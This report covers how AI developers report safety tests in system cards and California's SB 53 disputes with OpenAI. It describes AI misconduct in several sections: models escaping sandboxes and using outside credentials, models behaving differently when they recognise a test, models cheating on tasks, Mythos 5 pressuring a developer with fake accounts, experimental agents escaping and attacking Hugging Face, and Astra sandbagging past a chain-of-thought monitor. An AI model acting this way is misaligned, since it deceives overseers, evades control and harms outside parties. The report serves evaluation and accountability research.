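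## Reporting standards for safety tests in system cards

Most developers in the Transparency Index published test results in 2025, but few gave enough detail for an outsider to interpret or repeat the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard that lists 28 things a system card should state about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the list would also suit tests for hacking and other dangers.

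### What one score leaves out

Suppose Halden's system card says only, "Halden-4.1 scored 52% on our virology test, below our level of concern." The table lists STREAM's six groups of criteria, with an example of what each could reveal about that score.

| Group | What the system card should state | What a reader might learn about the 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The ability and danger in question, the scores that would show the ability to be present or absent, and an example question with an answer | The questions came from a school textbook, so even 100% would prove little |
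| Construction and scoring | The number and format of the questions, how the testers wrote and checked the marking criteria, and who or what graded the answers | Another AI model did the grading, and nobody compared its marks with an expert's |
| Elicitation (how testers draw out the model's best work) | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts and tools | The model knew more answers but refused to give them |
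| Performance | The average or best score, the number of runs, the margin of error, and results under other conditions | Halden ran the test once, with 33 questions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test and who they were, or why a human comparison makes no sense | Expert virologists scored 45% |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast for coming models, the time staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them | Two of Halden's five reviewers thought the model was dangerous |

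Safeguards can greatly change what a score means. If Halden-4.1 knows the answers to 80% of the questions but its safeguards make it refuse 35% of them at random, it scores 52%, but would score 80% for someone who gets around the safeguards. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by stating in one sentence which safeguards were on. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company tested responses to challenging prompts without system-level safeguards, except when it was testing the protections for users under 18, which it left on.

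The number of attempts matters as much. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker gets several tries at making the model misbehave, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. A model that gives unsafe help in 1% of independent attempts will do so at least once in 63% of series of 100 attempts, so a developer could accurately report it as 99% safe or as failing 63% of the time, depending on whether the developer counts single attempts or whole series.

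With 33 questions and about half the answers right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 17 percentage points, so Halden's 52% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 69%.

Outside evaluators can also test a different version of a model from the one customers get. METR (2026), for example, evaluated an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Because METR identified the snapshot, readers know that the findings may not apply exactly to the released model.

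Readers also need to know what result would have changed the developer's decision. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer in which a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting, and a higher score means further tests are needed. The fictional developer in this example registered the threshold with an outside body before running the test. To earn full credit, a real developer must say whether it set its threshold before or after the test.

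Unless developers state which test results would cross a risk threshold, readers can't tell whether any result would have stopped a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, but complained that it was unclear what score would have reached it. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist raised a broader version of this problem about the Claude 4 system card, suggesting that Anthropic might have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive. nostalgebraist did not believe that Claude 4 was deceptive, but little of that confidence came from the card.

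A system card gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. Information counts only if it is in the card itself, so references to a website, such as those Anthropic gives in its answers to the G7 questionnaire, would earn nothing. McCaslin and colleagues stress that they grade the reporting and not the tests, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a very bad test.

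### Three system cards against the checklist

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose cards that were already among the most detailed. All three were published before STREAM, so no developer could have written its card to fit the checklist.

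For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the card separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. Only one researcher did the first grading of the Gemini card. The researchers then sent their judgments to the companies and considered any objections.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The developers did better collectively. At least one of them partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. (The total is 23 rather than 28 presumably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.)

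None of the three cards met the other seven standards. No card included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusion about the model's abilities. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain what combination of results would have changed its overall judgment.

Three cases show how much a missing detail can matter:

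- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden real progress in a dangerous field. The makers published their recommended format after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned that the format affected the result.
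- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and came close on the rest. On the virology test, however, the humans had taken the harder version.
- Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing one. Readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

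The sample is small, and the people who graded the cards also helped write the standard. Reed and colleagues accept that others might grade some items differently, and they think reporting has become more detailed over time. Still, some of the gaps would take almost no effort to close. For example, a developer can copy the number of questions or the human score from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Researchers in medicine have run trials to test whether giving people a checklist makes them report more.

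### Checking 100,000 results by software

Grading three cards by hand took three people and a round of meetings, which would be impractical for every published result. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built software that collects results from existing databases and checks them automatically. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. (That is the total in the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 101,955, and the two also disagree on whether the researchers interviewed 10 people or 12.)

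The software checks for the settings needed to repeat a test, such as the prompt template, the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. It flags a result if any setting in the minimum set is missing.

To find scores that readers should not compare, the software first identifies exactly what each score measures. For example, a source may report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", but the figure is its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version, so it isn't comparable with another model's score on the whole benchmark. The software then flags differences in how organisations ran the same test, and scores on that test that differ by more than 5% between organisations.

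At least one of the minimum settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. When a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the outside party's reports included 16.6% of the settings and the developer's included none. Documentation of the typical benchmark was 10.7% complete.

For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare a score with. Where several organisations had reported results for the same pair, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Scores can differ because the test settings differed, without anyone misreporting them, but readers can't distinguish this from inflated scores unless the settings are published.

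These figures probably overstate somewhat how much developers leave unreported. The software reads databases, so a field can be empty because nobody copied the setting from the original document. The collection also includes mathematics and coding benchmarks, so it cannot show how well developers report safety tests in particular. The study by Reuel and colleagues shares STREAM's main limitation, and they warn that completeness does not measure rigour.

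### Publishing the best of several results

A developer can fill in every field for a published result and still mislead readers by leaving out other results. Suppose Halden trains several variants of a model, all of which refuse exactly 90% of dangerous requests in the long run, and tests each on 200 requests. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of about 2.1 percentage points. If Halden publishes only the highest rate, it will tend to overstate how often the model refuses.

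The expected gain depends on k, the number of variants the developer tested. If Φ(x) is the probability that one normally distributed error is below x, the probability that k independent errors are all below x is Φ(x)^k. This gives the distribution of the largest error, and therefore its average.

| Equally good variants | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Expected published refusal rate | Chance that the whole 95% interval is above the true rate |
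|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 22% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 94.2% | 50% |

Halden cuts its published failure rate from 10% to 5.8% by testing 27 variants, without making anything safer. It calculates the margin of error as though it had tested only one variant, so readers can't rely on that margin to account for the drop. The drop is smaller if every variant faces the same requests, since the variants will tend to fail on the same ones.

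The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), which found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Picking the best of several models is a normal part of development. The variants presumably differed in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead was real and part was luck. Running the winner through a fresh test separates the two, because the luck does not carry over.

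Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not safety. McCaslin and colleagues cite the work as a warning that the same thing might happen with safety tests. Their checklist asks for the number of runs and the exact model version. It doesn't explicitly ask how many variants the developer tried and dropped, so a developer in Halden's position could truthfully report one run of one version.

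### From 39% to 3.1%

Selection is only one way a comparison between models can go wrong. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Four days earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 with such a comparison. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

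Chance could not plausibly produce such a large fall unless the test had only a handful of scenarios. (It could easily explain the gap between Mythos 5.2 and another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, which scored 3.3%.) But the fall shows that the model improved only if several other things stayed the same:

- Both models faced the same scenarios, in a sandbox with the same weaknesses.
- The same act counted as a failure, and the same person or program did the grading.
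- Both had the same instructions, tools and time. If Mythos 5.2 had less time, it had fewer chances to find a way out.
- Both had the same number of attempts at each scenario, and Anthropic counted repeated failures in the same way.
- The same safeguards were on. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has the stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. The model's version number alone therefore doesn't settle what the testers used.
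- Anthropic had not trained Mythos 5.2 on these scenarios or close copies of them.
- Both models were equally likely to recognise that they were in a test, and to behave differently if they did.

Developers can meet several of these conditions by rerunning the old model alongside the new one. OpenAI does this in the GPT-6 Astra card and warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable, because tests, graders and policies change. It adds that the figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. A reader who finds different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol in two cards therefore cannot tell whether the test or the model changed.

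### When the model recognises the test

The last condition is the hardest to meet. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in one of its tests a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.)

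Anthropic's own measure is stricter because it requires signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met that standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

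How much of Mythos 5.2's improvement is real may depend on how often it recognised the sandbox test. Suppose that it behaved perfectly whenever it recognised the test, and that recognition had no effect on Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 92% of the scenarios, it could have failed in 39% of the others and still had an overall failure rate of 3.1%, so none of the improvement would be real. If it recognised only 43%, its failure rate in the others would be 5.4%, still about a seventh of Mythos 5's rate. These recognition figures don't show which case is closer to the truth, because both come from other tests, and a model can consider that something might be a test without acting on it.

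Experiments suggest that the effect is real but unpredictable. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the author added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The author tested only one task, over a couple of days, and calls the work very tentative.

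Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result at OpenAI. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Stating the test's purpose changed the model's success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if it was wrong. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the purpose it infers.

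During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

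A model's belief that it is being tested weakens the evidence from good behaviour more than the evidence from bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

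A developer could report how often each model recognised that it was being tested, and run the same scenarios with and without clues that reveal the test. If the failure rate stays the same, readers can give the result more weight. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use. This addresses the same problem more directly, but it relies on private records that outsiders can't check.

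### Change logs

Even a well-described result is hard to check if the developer has since edited the card. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 with a dated change log at the top, which had six entries by the end of the month. On 9 September, OpenAI added that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had run the test with the wrong settings. The same day, it noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. This lets readers see how much the change of test alone affects a score.

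However, the log leaves out information that readers need to check some changes. The entry on HealthBench doesn't give the old scores. OpenAI also removed a chart "to reduce confusion", but readers who never saw the chart can't judge whether it was confusing. The card's opening summary has a paragraph claiming that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, which ends with a sentence about limitations, including those "introduced by evaluation awareness". The same paragraph in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page dated the day of the launch, has no such sentence. Either OpenAI added it to the card later, or the two texts differed from the start. The log mentions changes to the alignment section but not to the summary, so only a saved copy of the original card could show which happened.

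Anthropic keeps a similar log. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company recorded that it had removed a quotation attributed to that model because another model had produced it. Without this entry, readers would have needed the first version to discover the false attribution.

Outsiders can keep their own copies of system cards. For each version of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, ConductAtlas (2026) stores a code calculated from the text, which changes if the text does. In September 2026, a changed code revealed an edit to the card, which was by then more than a year old. The edit affected only references and links, but the method would also detect a changed test score.

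### Hazards and spoiled tests

Developers have two good reasons to withhold some of the information STREAM recommends reporting. A detailed test question about a pathogen can help someone who wants to build a weapon, and publishing test material can make the test less reliable for later models. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an unusual case of the second problem. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and its answers had leaked into papers and posts online. In some runs, Opus 4.6 also recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

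McCaslin and colleagues let developers redact dangerous details from a system card without losing points, but the developer must give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement about them in the card. This also helps readers tell whether a developer withheld something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. A developer can't use the hazard as an excuse to hide a bad result if an institute has seen the missing material and says what it checked.

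Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one example question spoils a test far less than publishing the whole set. Most of the checklist gives away no answers, since a model gains nothing from learning, for example, that a test had 200 questions and five attempts at each. Cam (2026) proposes in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that developers also filter descriptions of particular tests out of their training data, though a model that can search the web during the test could still find them.

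The reply is weaker for tests of behaviour than for the knowledge tests that STREAM covers. Under STREAM's first criterion, developers state what each test is meant to measure. Hsu and Arnesen found that knowing a test's purpose can change a model's behaviour. If later models learn the purpose from system cards, publishing it could distort the next year's results. For such tests, a developer could publish the purpose in general terms and give the exact scenarios only to an independent party.

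That makes the independence of the outside party more important. METR disclosed that it drafted its summary for the Mythos 5.2 card, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version, so readers can take this into account. STREAM's summary checklist has no item on who could edit an outside party's statement.

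## California's law and the dispute over OpenAI's safety reports

Developers can ignore the G7 questionnaire, the Transparency Index and STREAM and face little more than criticism. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required some self-reports since January 2026. Developers still write their own safety frameworks, but they must follow them and may not mislead the public about them.

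A watchdog claims that OpenAI left promised risk ratings out of its system cards. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading claims about safety and lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

### What the law adds

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* places the law's heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

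| Subject | What a large developer must do | What outsiders can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one that covers ten subjects, follow it, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days | The developer's conduct with its promises |
| New models | Publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The summaries with the framework |
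| Internal use | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | Nothing, because the public does not see them |
| Honesty | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework | The statement with any other evidence |
| Redactions | Describe and justify what it removes from a published document, and keep the full text for five years | Only the description, unless the state obtains the full text |

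The ban on false statements exempts those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a software fault led Halden to report a refusal rate of 97% instead of 91%, then to qualify for the exemption, Halden would have to show that it reported the figure in good faith and had reasonable grounds to trust the software.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a false statement, a missing report or a breach of the developer's own framework can cost the developer up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under this law, so a watchdog or customer who discovers a broken promise can publicise it but can't take the developer to court.

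SB 53 thus imposes a legal penalty for lying, which voluntary schemes lack. It does much less to make developers report in detail. They must summarise their results, but the law only encourages them to match the industry's best reporting practices. Halden could probably comply with a summary that gave a test score but omitted the number of trials and the safeguards in use.

### An argument over "ambiguous" wording

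The first public dispute under SB 53 began within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. It said OpenAI had released the model without them.

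In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. The model had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed that it lacked the ability, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

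Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's case and points to a tension within the safety report. In the introduction, OpenAI says it is "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

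OpenAI may have intended the narrower rule all along. But it published the clarification together with the model that benefited from it, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI always meant this or made a new exception. Readers could have told the difference if OpenAI had clarified the rule before testing the model. The narrower rule is also harder to check because it depends on an ability that OpenAI cannot reliably measure.

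The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework as well. The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasing danger for every category except manipulation.

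The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI assigned no tier in any category in its reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that companies may choose their own rules under SB 53 but must then follow them.

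It is less clear whether OpenAI promised to publish tiers, because its framework contains no explicit promise to do so. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each category, but OpenAI's wording is looser. The company says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, then publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere.

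SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring developers to publish summaries of the assessments they made under their frameworks and of the results. If OpenAI gave Astra a tier for loss of control, that tier is arguably one of the results it must summarize. If OpenAI gave none, it would need to explain how it reviewed the tiers for each category, or why assigning one was not appropriate or practicable.

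Readers can work out some of the missing tiers for themselves, because OpenAI rated Astra under the older Preparedness Framework.

| Category | New framework | Astra's system card | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | "Critical" | 3, since the definitions of "Critical" and Tier 3 are almost identical |
| CBRN weapons | Three tiers | "High" for biology and chemistry | 2, at least for those two fields |
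| Harmful manipulation | No tiers defined | No tier | Unknown |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | Below "High" for AI self-improvement, with many separate tests of deception and evasion | Unknown |

Forlini's statement that the cards contain no section corresponding to any of the four categories is overstated, because Astra's card has long sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The Midas Project has a stronger case on loss of control, which has no category of its own in the Preparedness Framework.

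The missing judgment matters because the evidence on Astra is mixed. Under the new framework, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection by various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). When OpenAI told Astra to answer questions wrongly on purpose and hide this, a monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI told Astra to secretly carry out acts of sabotage, a specialised monitor that could also see its actions caught almost all of them.

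One reader might put Astra in Tier 1 and another in Tier 2. OpenAI reported plenty of measurements but didn't state the conclusion its framework seems to call for.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It said it invests heavily in evaluating new risks and developing safeguards, and shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. In a further statement, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" to the most serious risks and said it uses the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with particular regulations.

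OpenAI described the relationship between the two documents in much the same way before the allegation, on the page announcing its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If the new framework mainly translates OpenAI's existing ratings for regulators, a rating of "Critical" might serve as well as "Tier 3". That defence works for cyberattacks and reasonably well for biology and chemistry, but not for loss of control, where OpenAI has no older rating to translate except the one for self-improvement.

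Anyone can search the cards and confirm that the tiers are missing. The Midas allegation became public 11 days after Astra's release, although the first of the three cards had been available since June. Deciding whether the missing tiers break the law is much harder. The maximum penalty is also uncertain, because it would be $3 million if each incomplete report counts as one violation and $12 million if each missing tier does.

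### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. The case arose from an incident in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to a letter from US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), OpenAI first disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

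The incident itself is common ground, and OpenAI refers to it repeatedly in Astra's system card. The lawsuit concerns what the company had said and known beforehand. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that:

- OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.
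- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.
- It obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that it believes them to be true but may not know them first-hand. In its complaint, the state also notes OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If that is true, it helps OpenAI rebut a charge that it knowingly hid the escape, but it supports the charge that its oversight was far from constant.

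OpenAI had given its account of the incident in Astra's card, ten weeks before the suit. It wrote that the incident had exposed vulnerabilities and that it had responded with strict controls on training and evaluations. It also began to monitor all tool use by models based on Astra and required those models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them. The state, by contrast, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That disagreement depends on internal records from before July, so the controls OpenAI added afterwards can't settle it.

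### More than 80 incidents, or 27

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing" and that it had disclosed only 27 incidents to the public. The two figures may not count the same things, but if all 27 are among the more than 80, OpenAI had not disclosed more than 53 incidents, or about two thirds.

The public and private figures may count incidents differently. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI could count it as one incident, one per day, or one per system the agents entered. If the private figure splits up events that the public figure combines, the gap is smaller than it looks.

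The two counts may also cover different settings. The figure of 80 counts incidents in testing, whereas a public list could include incidents that happened while customers or employees were using a model. If ten of the 27 happened during such use, the public list would contain only 17 testing incidents, and more than 63 would be missing.

The counts may also differ in how severe an incident must be to be included. If an agent breaks a rule inside OpenAI's network without affecting anyone else, the incident might appear only in the private count. Such internal incidents are not necessarily minor, since the state alleges that agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Finally, the counts may end on different dates.

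The complaint alleges that OpenAI "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reported that agents "escaped containment" more than 80 times. This changes the meaning, because an agent can defy its instructions without leaving its test environment. Anyone who compares Katz's version with a public list of escapes may wrongly conclude that the list is incomplete.

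The difference between 80 and 27 therefore does not prove that OpenAI lied. It would contradict OpenAI if the company had presented the 27 as a complete list, and it would be an omission if the company had promised to report every such incident. To interpret the difference, an outsider would need both lists, with a date, setting and consequence for each entry. The state says it doesn't have that information either. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

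SB 53 would probably not have closed the gap. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but as enacted, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents could fall outside both definitions. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports it receives, but readers could not compare it with any one developer's own account.

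Outsiders already suspected that the public record was incomplete. In September, Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about evidence that its agents' efforts to evade safeguards had been "more sprawling and significant" than the company had disclosed. The figure of 80 emerged only after the Attorney General, who can issue subpoenas, began asking questions. Checking disclosures this way is slow and expensive. The complaint came four months after the attack, and its first page lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta.

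### Why the state relied on older laws

The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community. Several differences between these laws and SB 53 could explain the choice.

The older laws offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines. Fines could also be larger under the unfair competition law. Its maximum is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation. OpenAI has many millions of customers, and 400 misled customers would be enough to match SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

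Deception is also easier to prove under the unfair competition law. The state must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whereas SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. SB 53's ban also covers only statements about the developer's framework and about catastrophic risk, which Nolan summarises as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI could argue that a general assurance about its test environments did not concern risks on that scale.

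The wording of OpenAI's framework also leaves room to dispute whether the July incident violated it. OpenAI wrote that its risk processes apply to models it has released and "in some cases internally". The agents in July ran on experimental models, so OpenAI could say that the processes did not cover them. The framework also makes the more specific claim that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress [outgoing network connections] by default." The July incident bears directly on that claim, but OpenAI could reply that the restrictions existed and the agents got past them. The claim would then be true but much less reassuring than it sounds.

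None of this shows that OpenAI complied with SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, the state can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, so SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. Unless it does, the suit will not resolve whether OpenAI had to publish its risk tiers.

### Do binding rules become vague rules?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules it can't break, and Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy because it defines risk tiers without committing Anthropic to any particular safeguards. The more detailed promises stayed in the policy, which was not legally binding.

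OpenAI now has a similar pair of documents, and some sentences in the one it wrote for regulators can't be falsified. Under SB 53, a framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That statement covers the required subject, but it would be true even if OpenAI never consulted anyone.

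xAI's experience shows why a company might prefer such language. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. As Gallagher recounts, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI explained that the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. Anyone could see the conflict by comparing two numbers. If xAI had promised only to "take honesty into account", there would have been no conflict to see.

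Google's framework falls between these extremes. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had also run more safety tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. This made Gallagher suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. SB 53 doesn't resolve such disputes, because each developer decides in its own framework when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

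Weak frameworks are common. When researchers graded 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria for good risk management, the best scored 35%, the worst 8% and the median 18%. But a single round of scores can't show that legal duties made the frameworks vaguer. That would require comparing the same companies' promises before and after the law, preferably alongside those of companies it doesn't cover.

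Gallagher considers SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million too small to deter violations by a company such as OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. Anthropic, with reported revenue of nearly $20 billion a year, takes in that much in less than half an hour. This creates a tension in Gallagher's argument, because such a small fine also wouldn't explain why a company would rewrite its rules. Companies may worry more about investigations, bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws. Their lawyers may also write cautiously out of habit, or because one document has to satisfy several governments. OpenAI uses its framework for both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice.

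Precise rules might also lead a company to overstate how safe its models are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, a strict threshold can give staff a motive to interpret test results generously.

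That risk is greatest when a rule requires a company to stop work. A promise to publish a rating is much easier to keep. California could let developers define their own tiers but require each report to state a tier for every category or explain why the developer did not assess it. Regulators wouldn't need to settle any scientific question, and an unexplained missing tier would be a clear violation.

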